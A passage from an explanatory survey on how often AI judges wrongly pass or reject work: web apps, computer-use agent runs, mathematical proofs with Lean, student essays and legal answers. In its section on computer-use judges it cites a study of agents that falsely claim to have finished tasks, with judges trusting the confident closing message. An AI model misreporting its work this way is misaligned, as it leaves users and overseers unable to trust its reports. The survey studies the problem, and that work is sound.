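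Li and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate across stages. A planner turned the request into a list of checks, an agent, UI-TARS-1.5, clicked through the site to run them, and a summariser combined the results. Some plans were too general to distinguish good sites from bad ones, and others were so specific that a small difference in design counted as a failure. The agent sometimes got lost or misread what had happened.

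Suppose the plan is sound 90% of the time, the agent gets each click right 97% of the time, and the summary is right 95% of the time. A check that needs five clicks runs without error only 73% of the time (0.90 × 0.97⁵ × 0.95), and one that needs ten clicks only 63% of the time.

Clicking errors tend to make a working site look broken. Li and colleagues also ran 502 smaller checks, each asking whether a site could do one particular thing. Their published precision and recall imply that 56% of the functions worked, and the judges' error rates follow from that:

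| Judge | Evidence | Working functions passed | Broken functions passed | Accuracy | Judged success rate (true: 56%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Code | 90% | 44% | 75% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Code | 94% | 51% | 74% | 75% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Operating the site | 70% | 19% | 75% | 47% |

GPT-4.1 and UI-TARS-1.5 were equally accurate, but GPT-4.1 overstated success by about 14 points and UI-TARS-1.5 understated it by about 8. GPT-4.1 could find code that seemed to provide a function but couldn't observe it failing in use. UI-TARS-1.5 operated the site and could detect such failures, but it attributed some of its own mistakes to the site. Judges that operate the deliverable can also overstate success, as the one that opened freelancers' CAD files did by passing far too much work.

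Both kinds of judge could be too literal. One request called for a row of stars to rate a "Demonstration", and the site had one labelled "Presentation". Human graders accepted it as equivalent, but both AI judges rejected it.

### Judging agents that use a computer

Computer-use agents click and type in a browser or another program, for example to book a flight. Their judges usually look at screenshots taken along the way. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared two established judges with its own Universal Verifier on two sets of human-graded runs, one of 140 and one of 106.

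| Judge | Model | Bad runs passed (140 / 106 runs) | Good runs rejected (140 / 106 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The older judges wrongly passed far fewer runs when moved to a stronger model, but they also rejected more good ones. The Universal Verifier uses the same model and wrongly passed even fewer runs, which Rosset and colleagues credit to its design. It writes a rubric before it sees the run, so the agent's behaviour can't influence the criteria. It then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, which makes it less likely to overlook a brief error in the middle of a long run. It also checks separately for things the user didn't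 ask for, such as a warranty added to the shopping basket.

Benchmark scores depended heavily on the choice of judge. On WebVoyager, an agent running on GPT-5 scored 90.6% with the original judge and 71.0% with the new one, the Universal Verifier. A smaller agent, Fara-7B, fell from 74.6% to 37.9%. Some of the new scores are probably too low. The Universal Verifier rejected 31% of the good runs in the set of 106. At that rate, it could not have given the GPT-5 agent more than 69%, so its error rates must have been different on that agent's work. The agent's true success rate could still be well above 71.0%.

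People also missed failures. The annotators graded the 106 runs on their own, then again after reading the verifier's reasoning. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The verifier had pointed out real faults in some of these runs, but the annotators may also have deferred to it.

AI judges pass some failed runs because they trust the agent's own report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines runs in which an agent claims to have finished a task that it hasn't, and finds that AI judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. The original WebVoyager judge read the agent's final answer but not the record of its actions. WebJudge, which read the record but not the final answer, passed fewer bad runs, although the two judges also differed in other ways.

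Leniency also depends on the model behind the judge. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested judges on 931 runs by agents operating Android phones, and accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. They then examined the runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini there were 48, of which 30 were successful runs that were rejected, often because the judge relied on the last screenshot and missed a success earlier in the run. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B there were 78, of which 71 were failed runs that were passed. It accepted half-finished tasks and overlooked conditions, such as a requirement that a car park be the nearest one. Judges differed in strictness in a similar way on the coding criteria in RuVerBench.

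Reducing wrong passes can make the estimated success rate less accurate. In the phone study, when a run needed approval from at least three of six GPT-5-mini judges to pass, about 12% of the bad runs and 93% of the good ones passed. The judged success rate was 55%, close to the true 53%. Requiring five approvals cut the share of bad runs that passed to about 4%, but only 67% of good runs passed and the judged rate fell to 37%. The stricter rule is better for deciding which individual runs to trust, but it gives a worse estimate of how often the agents succeed.

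In *OpenComputer* (2026), a coded checker gave the same verdict as human annotators on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while an AI judge using the same checklist did so on 95. The judge relied on what was visible on the screen, where a nearly correct result can look finished. The checker read the program's exact internal state. In the 3D program Blender, for instance, the evidence may be in an intermediate file that no screenshot shows. The result supports the view in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) that a judge adds most value when it reads evidence the worker did not use.

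But someone has to write such a checker for each task, and a mistake in the checker can look like a mistake by the agent. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts recorded failures into real agent failures, correct work that the checker rejected, impossible tasks, and cases with unclear evidence.

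## Mathematical proofs: lenient AI graders and mechanical checkers

A proof is a chain of steps from accepted facts to a conclusion. A grader can't test a proof written in ordinary language by running it, as a programmer can with code, and so has to decide whether each step follows from the ones before it. One false step can ruin the whole proof, because everything after it may depend on it.

A false step can also read exactly like a true one. Suppose someone tries to prove that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* by testing the values from 0 to 39 and stating that the pattern continues. All forty results are prime, but *n* = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The same statement might be correct in another proof, so the grader has to do some of the mathematics to tell the difference.

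Experts also struggle to find errors in proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts that several mathematicians had been intensively checking the proof Andrew Wiles presented in June 1993 for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles spent about a year repairing it and published the correct proof in 1995.

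### Olympiad solutions in 2025

In an early test on proofs, AI judges overstated success by some of the largest margins on record. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a total of 42, and each model tried every problem four times. Four experienced olympiad mathematicians graded the proofs, two working independently on each problem.

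Three models then graded the same solutions. They had the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of graded work.

| Graded model | People | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
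| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |
| Average of all eleven | 4.6 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 9.4 |

OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own solutions almost 22 times as many points as people did. The ratio is so high partly because people gave those solutions close to zero. For DeepSeek-R1, which people scored highest, o3-mini's total was only about 1.5 times the total people gave. But o3-mini also ranked the models incorrectly. It put QwQ first, although people had placed it near the bottom, and DeepSeek-R1 ninth.

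o4-mini came much closer to the human scores, but it favoured OpenAI's models. Petrov and colleagues estimated that it gave their solutions 41.3% more points. The solutions themselves offered little warning of failure, because the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Models also often assumed that a pattern in small cases held in general, as in the example of the primes.

These models are now old, but newer judges still have trouble with the same six problems. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, started from correct solutions and planted errors that should lower the score by a certain number of points. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions. Even when given a correct solution and the marking scheme, Kimi K2.5 scored them an average of 2.24 points too high on a 7-point scale. Qwen3.5-27B was 1.73 points too high and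 Gemini 3 Pro 1.35, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was 0.69 points too low.

Ospanov and colleagues also tried to improve the judges by having a model write an argument for each of the eight possible grades, then repeatedly rate how fair the arguments are, concentrating on the most promising grades. This cut Kimi's average error from 2.24 points to 0.20. But its agreement with the experts, measured by a version of κ that penalises large disagreements more heavily, rose only from 0.20 to 0.35, compared with 0.76 between the two experts. The method removed most of the bias but didn't make Kimi a good judge of individual proofs. It also needs a correct solution to compare with, so it can't grade a proof of something new.

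### QEDBench: university proofs

University-level proofs can show whether an AI judge is too harsh as well as too lenient, because many of them are correct. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) contains 272 problems from ten subjects, from number theory to algorithms, at late undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs. All 48 human graders had at least taken PhD-level courses, and each graded proofs in their own field. Two people graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The grading took over 1,000 hours.

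A proof could score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, and 0.9 or above counted as a pass. The difference between 0.75 and 0.9 can be subtle. One problem concerns a network in which any group of exactly half the points has many neighbours. A proof might apply this fact to a larger group. The conclusion is still true, because the larger group contains one of exactly half the points, but the proof should include this step. Under the rubric, a proof that omits the step can still score 0.9 and pass if the step was clearly intended, but it scores 0.75 and fails if it appears to rest on a misunderstanding of the condition.

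Seven AI judges graded the proofs against rubrics that the experts had refined. People passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table gives the published error rates for three judges. The missing rates for good proofs are calculated from *p* = *s*·θ + *f*·(1 − θ). The last column applies the same error rates to a harder set of problems, where only 10% of proofs are good.

| Judge | Judged pass rate (true: 67.7%) | Bad proofs passed (*f*) | Good proofs passed (*s*) | Judged pass rate if the true rate were 10% |
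|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 98% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 91% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 87.7% | 44% |

Llama passed bad proofs about as often as most of the judges of student feedback passed invalid comments. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the human pass rate, but only because it rejected more good proofs than the others. Its false acceptance rate was slightly higher than GPT-5.2 Pro's. On problems that models rarely solve, both judges would overstate the success rate by a factor of more than four.

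The bias varied greatly between subjects. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, Llama's average score was 0.36 above the human average, and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. DeepSeek-V3's largest upward bias in any subject was 0.20, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.18. The bias was smaller across all subjects combined. Human graders averaged 0.795, while Llama averaged 0.901, Qwen 0.878, Gemini 3.0 Pro 0.855 and GPT-5.2 Pro 0.830.

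In complex analysis, by contrast, DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 too low and Grok 4 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues explain that experts accept a standard calculation with its routine steps left out, but these judges took off marks for the omissions. The researchers attribute the leniency in combinatorics to proofs that look rigorous but contain errors.

Part of the difference is probably also due to graders having more chances to pass a wrong proof when most of the proofs are wrong. Combinatorics was among the hardest subjects for the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only 27.3% of the combinatorics problems, compared with 100% of those in differential equations.

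### What failed to make the judges stricter

Changing the instructions hardly helped. Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second rubric that penalised advanced theorems used without proof. The correlation between its scores and the human scores was 0.69 with the first rubric and 0.67 with the second. The test is not entirely fair, because people had graded only by the first rubric, so a judge that applied the second should have agreed with them less. But GPT-5.2 Pro's scores barely changed, which suggests that it largely did not apply the added rule. The lenient judges were still lenient when asked for a simple pass or fail.

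In the main experiment, judges had to give a score before writing any explanation, which might have encouraged careless grading. But in separate runs where they could write a critique, they often described serious mathematical flaws and still gave a passing or generous score.

Qwen and Llama had a weak tendency to give higher scores to proofs dense with mathematical typesetting, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.16. Judges also gave little advantage to their own family of models. The largest was 0.03 after allowing for the quality of each proof, so the strong preference that o4-mini showed in the olympiad study is not typical of every judge.

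### Hard2Verify: marking every step

A single score for a proof doesn't show which mistakes a judge missed, so Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark every step in *Hard2Verify*. They took 80 problems from ten recent olympiads and collected solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. After removing unsuitable ones, they had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. The mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking and reviewing them, and found 58% of the steps correct, counting any step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong.

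Of the 29 judges the researchers tested, GPT-5 had the highest balanced accuracy (86.5%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.4%). The weakest judges approved nearly everything. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it passed about 98% of the correct steps but also 86% of the wrong ones. Llama 3.3 70B passed 90% of the wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 about 56%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 21%.

Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model used as a judge, approved a solution by Gemini that showed two expressions were equal at a single point, then treated them as equal everywhere and matched up their coefficients. This reasoning fails for *x*² and *x*, which are equal when *x* is 1 but not when *x* is 2. The judge also approved a proof by Claude that split a problem into cases and left one out. Every sentence in such a proof can be true, so a judge has to notice that a case is missing.

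Most judges were better at deciding whether a whole solution was correct than at marking every step, because a bad solution usually contains several wrong steps and the judge needs to catch only one. GPT-5's balanced accuracy rose to 89.7% when it judged whole solutions. It fell to 70.6% when GPT-5 had to name the first wrong step, or 76.7% when GPT-5 marked every step and the researchers took the first one marked wrong. Marking every step helped Gemini even more, raising its accuracy from 52.5% to 66.1%, but it made some weaker judges worse.

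Process reward models, which are specialised judges trained to score the steps of a solution, did poorly on *Hard2Verify*. One of the best, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 37.3, compared with 78.3 on the same task in ProcessBench, an older and easier benchmark. Good results on easy mathematics are therefore weak evidence that a judge will grade hard proofs well.

Longer reasoning improved the judges' scores. The test's main score averages a judge's accuracy on correct steps and on wrong ones in a way that falls sharply if either is low. With more reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's score rose from 61.5 to 74.6, GPT-OSS-20B's from 59.7 to 70.9, and GPT-5's by about 12%. But taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from GPT-OSS-20B made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge has to work through the steps in order, which combining quick verdicts can't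 replace.

The results for self-checking were mixed. Gemini rejected a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. This may reflect favouritism, or Gemini's errors may have been less obvious, since they were also the hardest for GPT-5 to catch. GPT-5 was more reliable when checking its own work.

All three models graded a larger share of their own steps accurately than they had solved correctly, and Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But that is a low bar, because a model can match its solving rate by approving every step. If 60% of its steps are right and it approves all of them, 60% of its grades are correct.

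### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians can avoid relying on a reader's skill by writing the proof in a formal language. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps.

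Lean is a widely used programming language for this purpose. The author writes the theorem as code, then a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms (the basic assumptions of mathematics), definitions or results it has already checked. The proof has to include steps that a textbook would skip as obvious. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof, however persuasive it looks.

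Unless its kernel has a bug, a mechanical checker never accepts an invalid proof of the statement as written in the code. But it can't check a proof in ordinary English until someone has translated it into code, so a failed attempt at translation doesn't show that the original proof was wrong. Translation used to be so slow that few people attempted it for long proofs.

AI has made translation much faster. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic, the proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher gave occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to prioritize. Nobody could grade that much text by reading it, and no AI judge discussed above could be trusted to. Lean's kernel could check it without mathematical insight. This closes the verification gap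 for such work, because the checker doesn't have to be as capable as the author.

Such a proof needs a few more checks before anyone relies on it. Lean lets an author leave a placeholder for a missing proof or add new axioms, and either could hide a gap. Anthropic's proof has no placeholders and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Someone also has to run the checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, describes how his computer ran out of memory. He could confirm that the code worked only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Lean has had at least one bug that threatened its reliability, so Anthropic also checked the proof with a second, independently written kernel.

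Mathematicians had accepted Wiles's proof for three decades, so the main achievement was the checking. The classification of finite simple groups shows that such checking can also find mistakes. The theorem gives a complete list of these groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) reports that the company's staff and dozens of AI agents produced a complete Lean proof in 24 days.

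Most of the errors they found in the published work were minor, such as misprints, but 34 departures from the published record needed real attention. The most serious concerned a key result, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Axiom's team proved it a different way. Human experts had accepted the faulty proof, so their false acceptance rate is also above zero.

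### Checking that the statement is the right one

Lean checks the proof of the statement in the code, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. The Xena post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it.

A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. Suppose someone stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for exponents that are multiples of 4. Fermat himself could prove that version. Lean would correctly accept the proof, and a careless reader might think it settled the whole theorem.

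The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check. It is a few lines long, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that its version matched the one in Mathlib, a library that human experts have reviewed. The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of 26 exceptional groups. In November 2026, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked those groups' definitions carefully. He considered the proof itself the strongest evidence that they were right. If a definition had left out a group that belongs on the list, the theorem would have been false and could not have been proved. But this reasoning doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, since a longer list would make the theorem easier to prove.

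In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but an evaluator who counted every paper with valid Lean code as verified would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

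The formal proof can also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An AI translating a proof can repair or replace a faulty argument so that Lean accepts the formal version. The theorem is then proved, but the written proof may still be wrong. This matters a great deal to someone grading the written proof, as the human graders for QEDBench did, but little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

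*QEDBench* gives two reasons for using human graders instead of Lean. A model might prove a different statement from the one intended, and the models of the time often failed to write Lean proofs at this level. The second reason is much weaker since the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026), a reply to the benchmark, argues that evaluators should stop grading written proofs and check only whether the formal statement is right. People would then have far less to read, but this works only where someone can state exactly what counts as success.

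### Why a floor plan has no such checker

Nobody can write an equally complete statement of what makes a floor plan acceptable. A program can check that the room sizes add up, that doors have space to open and that a bath fits between two walls. But it relies on the measurements it is given, so if the client's drawing is out of date, the plan can pass every check and still not fit the building. The program also can't prove from axioms that the client will find the layout convenient or attractive.

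A market report has the same problem. Software can redo its sums and confirm that each quotation appears in its source. But a grader needs judgement and facts from outside the text to decide whether a survey of 200 customers supports a forecast for a whole country, or whether the report has left out an important competitor. A list of formal requirements for the report would not remove that need, because it would be another rubric.

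Even in mathematics, stating exactly what is meant can take a lot of work. The Xena post describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem when the post appeared. The statement needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Mathematicians agree on what those lines should define, but two clients with the same bathroom may want different things, and neither may know exactly what they want until they see a plan they dislike.

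## Student essays and legal answers: where AI graders are lenient, harsh or drawn to the middle

A good essay is as hard to define as an acceptable floor plan, but universities mark essays all the time, so an AI judge's marks can be compared with plenty of human ones. Because examiners use a scale instead of pass or fail, the comparison also shows that AI judges tend to mark weak essays too high and strong ones too low. On legal answers, one judge was far too lenient, another was somewhat too strict, and a third was right on average.

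### 761 psychology essays

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report from a Cambridge-led project, compares AI marks with official marks for 761 essays. The essays came from 125 psychology undergraduates at three UK universities, who wrote them for 87 assignments between 2022 and 2025. Examiners had marked them in the usual way, from 0 to 100.

The AI judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers tried 27 prompts on each model, varying the detail about the marking criteria and the usual spread of marks. They chose each model's best prompt using 153 of the essays, then combined the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

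UK universities group marks into degree classes, usually with a First at 70 or above and a fail below 40. The table shows how often the combined AI mark fell in the same class as the official mark.

| University | Essays | Same class | Average difference in marks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

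Across all 761 essays, the AI and human marks fell in the same class about 44% of the time. Human markers also disagree about essays, and OpRaise considers the agreement at Cambridge close to that expected between two people, but agreement was lower at the other two universities. A university that adopted AI marking because of the Cambridge result could therefore be badly misled about its own essays.

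All three models gave marks that were too close to the middle. On average, they marked an essay several points lower if examiners had given it 75, and several points higher if examiners had given it 50. The AI and human marks matched, on average, somewhere between the upper 50s and the low 60s. Some prompts told the models to avoid this bias, but even the best prompts didn't remove it.

The models were much more consistent than accurate. When they marked 100 of the essays again over five days, Claude and Gemini gave the same mark at least 98% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 84% of the time. The models also agreed more with each other than with the examiners. On weighted κ, which penalises large disagreements more, every pair of models scored above 0.74, while agreement between the combined AI marks and the official marks ranged from 0.33 to 0.61. Averaging the models' marks couldn't remove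 a bias that all three shared.

The models also gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had a wider vocabulary, more complex sentences and more connecting words. These effects were mostly small, with vocabulary having the strongest. The examiners' marks barely showed the same pattern, which suggests that the models weren't just favouring these features because better students write this way. According to ai@cam (2026), the Cambridge programme that funded the work, project leader Deborah Talmi warned that heavy use of such models would make grades more uniform and reward style over substance.

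### Fifty bioscience essays

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found an even stronger pull towards the middle. They chose 50 first-year essays with a wide range of marks, each about 1,500 words long, from a course at a UK university. They then had two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, mark the essays on seven criteria.

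According to the researchers' statistical model, ChatGPT would give an average of about 66 to essays that the human marker had given 50, and about 67 to essays that the human marker had given 80. Its marks therefore hardly distinguished weak essays from excellent ones. For individual essays, ChatGPT's marks ranged from 24 points below the human mark to 21 points above it.

Whether ChatGPT was lenient overall depended on how the researchers presented the essays. The human average was 66.1. GPT-5.1 averaged 3.6 points lower when given only the rubric and the essay, but 7.3 points higher when it used the same rubric to mark all the essays one after another in a single chat. Kay and colleagues could not explain the change. When the researchers showed the models human marks, with or without the marker's feedback, some averages moved closer to the human average, but nearly all were still too high.

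GPT-4o's errors also varied by criterion. In the single chat, it overmarked content by 16.1 points on average, the largest difference for any criterion. It undermarked presentation the most, by 8 points, when it had only the rubric and the essay.

### How much of the pull is real?

Some of this pattern would appear even if the second marker were human, because of regression to the mean. Suppose two examiners give the same average mark of 62 with the same spread, and their marks have a correlation of 0.6. Essays that the first examiner marks at 75 will average about 70 from the second (62 + 0.6 × 13). Some of those essays got 75 partly because the first examiner happened to be generous, and the second examiner is unlikely to repeat that error.

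Regression to the mean probably exaggerates the result for the bioscience essays, because only one human marked each essay and the researchers used those marks to choose the essays. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that a consensus of several markers would have been a better standard.

But a second human marker's marks would be about as spread out as the first's. The AI marks were less spread out, so the AI judges did avoid high and low marks. In OpRaise, each model's marks had between 47% and 82% of the spread of the official marks. In the bioscience study, ChatGPT's marks on individual criteria had between 28% and 76% of the human spread.

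Kay and colleagues suspect the rubric is partly the cause, since top marks may differ only by words such as "excellent" and "outstanding". Experienced examiners have learned what these words mean in practice, but a model may have no clear basis for separating them. Caution could produce the same pattern, because a marker who can't tell how good an essay is will make smaller errors on average by guessing near the middle.

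### What it does to averages and success rates

A simple formula shows the effect on a group of essays. Let *m* be the human mark, *c* the mark at which the AI judge and people agree, and *k* the share of the distance from *c* that the judge preserves. The AI mark is then

*c* + *k*·(*m* − *c*)

With *c* = 60 and *k* = 0.6, an essay that deserves 30 gets 42, and one that deserves 82 gets about 73. The table applies this formula to three invented groups of five essays, with a pass mark of 40 and a First at 70.

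| Human marks | Average from people | Average from AI | Passes (people / AI) | Firsts (people / AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 36, 44, 52, 58 | 44 | 50.4 | 3 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 52, 56, 60, 64, 68 | 60 | 60 | 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 66, 71, 74, 77, 82 | 74 | 68.4 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 2 |

The same judge raises the weak group's average by 6.4 points and lowers the strong group's by 5.6, which shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to 18. If the groups were the work of two AI models, the judge would rank the models correctly but make the better one's lead look much smaller than it is.

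An essay needs a human mark of only about 27 to get 40, the pass mark, from this judge, so the judge can pass too many essays but never too few. An essay needs a human mark of about 77 to get 70, the mark for a First, so the judge can award too few Firsts but never too many. A judge drawn to the middle therefore overstates success when the cut-off is low and understates it when the cut-off is high.

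### A Polish law exam: 88 points instead of 25

Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts, take an exam that includes writing a judgment on an invented case in two hours. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three AI models write this judgment under the same time limit, with access to a database of laws and past rulings. The official exam committee and GPT-4o both marked the results. To pass, a candidate needs at least 50 points out of 100 and must make no fundamental errors.

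| Judgment written by | Total from committee | Total from GPT-4o | Use of law, from committee (out of 30) | Use of law, from GPT-4o (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three judgments, giving them an average of 25 points. GPT-4o gave each of them far more than 50 points, with an average of 88. It scored the worst judgment almost as high as the others and ranked Claude's first, although the committee preferred GPT-4.1's. Most of the overstatement came from the marks for legal substance. For language, GPT-4o gave each judgment 8 points out of 10, close to the 7 the committee gave the two better ones.

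GPT-4o had the official answers, so it didn't have to work out the law itself. According to them, the public body should have asked a bidder to complete a faulty document under Article 107(2) of the procurement law. Bielik's answer relied instead on Article 107(3), which prohibits adding to documents in some cases. GPT-4o marked this as "a minor discrepancy" and took off 2 points out of 30, but the committee concluded that Bielik had misidentified the central legal issue. Some judges of university proofs made the same kind of mistake, describing a serious flaw but still giving a good score.

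The study used only three judgments and one AI judge, which is now an old model, so it can't show how common such large errors are. The committee also knew that AI had written the judgments, which may have made it stricter. Its members denied this, saying that the work was much worse than that of human candidates. But they admitted that the judgments had looked convincing at first, and that GPT-4.1's seemed legitimate until one read it carefully.

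### German case solutions: right on average

A more recent judge did much better on German law exams. In these exams, students work through a set of facts in a fixed order, naming the legal rule, defining its terms, applying them to the facts and stating the result. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on 15 new cases. For each case, they selected one solution by a person without AI, one by a person with AI help and one by a model. Three people independently marked each of the 45 solutions without knowing who had written it.

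The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had an expert's solution and a rubric with ten criteria. Its average mark was within 0.01 points of the human average on a 100-point scale, but only because marks that were too high offset marks that were too low. On individual solutions, it was off by an average of 10.8 points. That is a large error, but the highest and lowest of the three human marks were 23.9 points apart on average. Nagl and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams, and only 42% of the marks were within one point of the average for that exam on Germany's 18-point scale.

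To test whether the judge could replace a human marker, the researchers also had the author of each case mark the solutions. They then compared how close the judge and each of the five human markers came to the author's marks, with a small allowance in the judge's favour. To pass, the judge had to match or beat at least half of the markers. It matched or beat three of the five on solutions written by people, with or without AI help, but none on solutions written by models.

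The judge's marks also correlated less with the human average on model-written solutions (0.64, compared with 0.76). With only 15 such solutions, that drop could be due to chance. But all six judges in the study did worse at replacing a human marker on model-written work, including those from companies whose models had not written the solution, so favouritism towards a judge's own family of models doesn't explain the result well. The result doesn't show whether the judges marked the models' solutions too high or too low.

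Even the three out of five is uncertain. Each person marked only 7 to 21 of the solutions, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of markers the judge could match runs from 15% to 95%.

### Fire-safety questions: a judge that was too strict

In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions that people had sent to the South Korean government about fire-safety rules, with the official answers. One person asked whether corridors, toilets and stairs count towards the floor area that determines how many people a sports centre may hold. GPT-4o answered such questions and then judged its own answers against the official ones. Two of the researchers also graded GPT-4o's answers and agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.88).

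| | Correct according to people | Wrong according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the AI judge | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Failed by the AI judge | 10.8% | 27.1% |

People accepted 72.0% of the answers, while GPT-4o accepted 62.1%, even though it was grading its own answers. It therefore understated success by about 10 percentage points. It accepted 85% of the answers that people accepted (*s*) and only about 3% of those they rejected (*f*).

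Most of the wrong rejections happened when the official answer was short. When GPT-4o gave a correct answer with more specific details, the judge tended to treat the additions as errors. It also rejected some correct answers as not specific enough. The few wrong passes were mostly general answers that left out something essential, such as which ministry was responsible.

The researchers were not legal experts and relied on the official answers and the relevant laws, so they may have missed subtle legal errors in the answers they accepted. If they did, the judge was less strict than it seems.

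### What separates these cases

| Work | Written by | Did the judge have a reference answer? | Result from people | Result from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology essays | Students | No | Wide range of marks | Weak essays too high, strong essays too low |
| Bioscience essays | Students | No | Average of 66.1 | Averages from 62.5 to 73.4 |
| Polish judgments | AI models | Yes | Average of 25 | Average of 88 |
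| German case solutions | People and AI models | Yes | Markers 23.9 points apart | Same average as people |
| Fire-safety answers | An AI model | Yes | 72.0% correct | 62.1% correct |

In both the Polish and the Korean study, GPT-4o graded legal answers written by AI models and had official answers to compare them with. It was far too lenient in one study and too strict in the other, so the choice of judge, the type of author and the presence of a reference answer can't explain the difference on their own.

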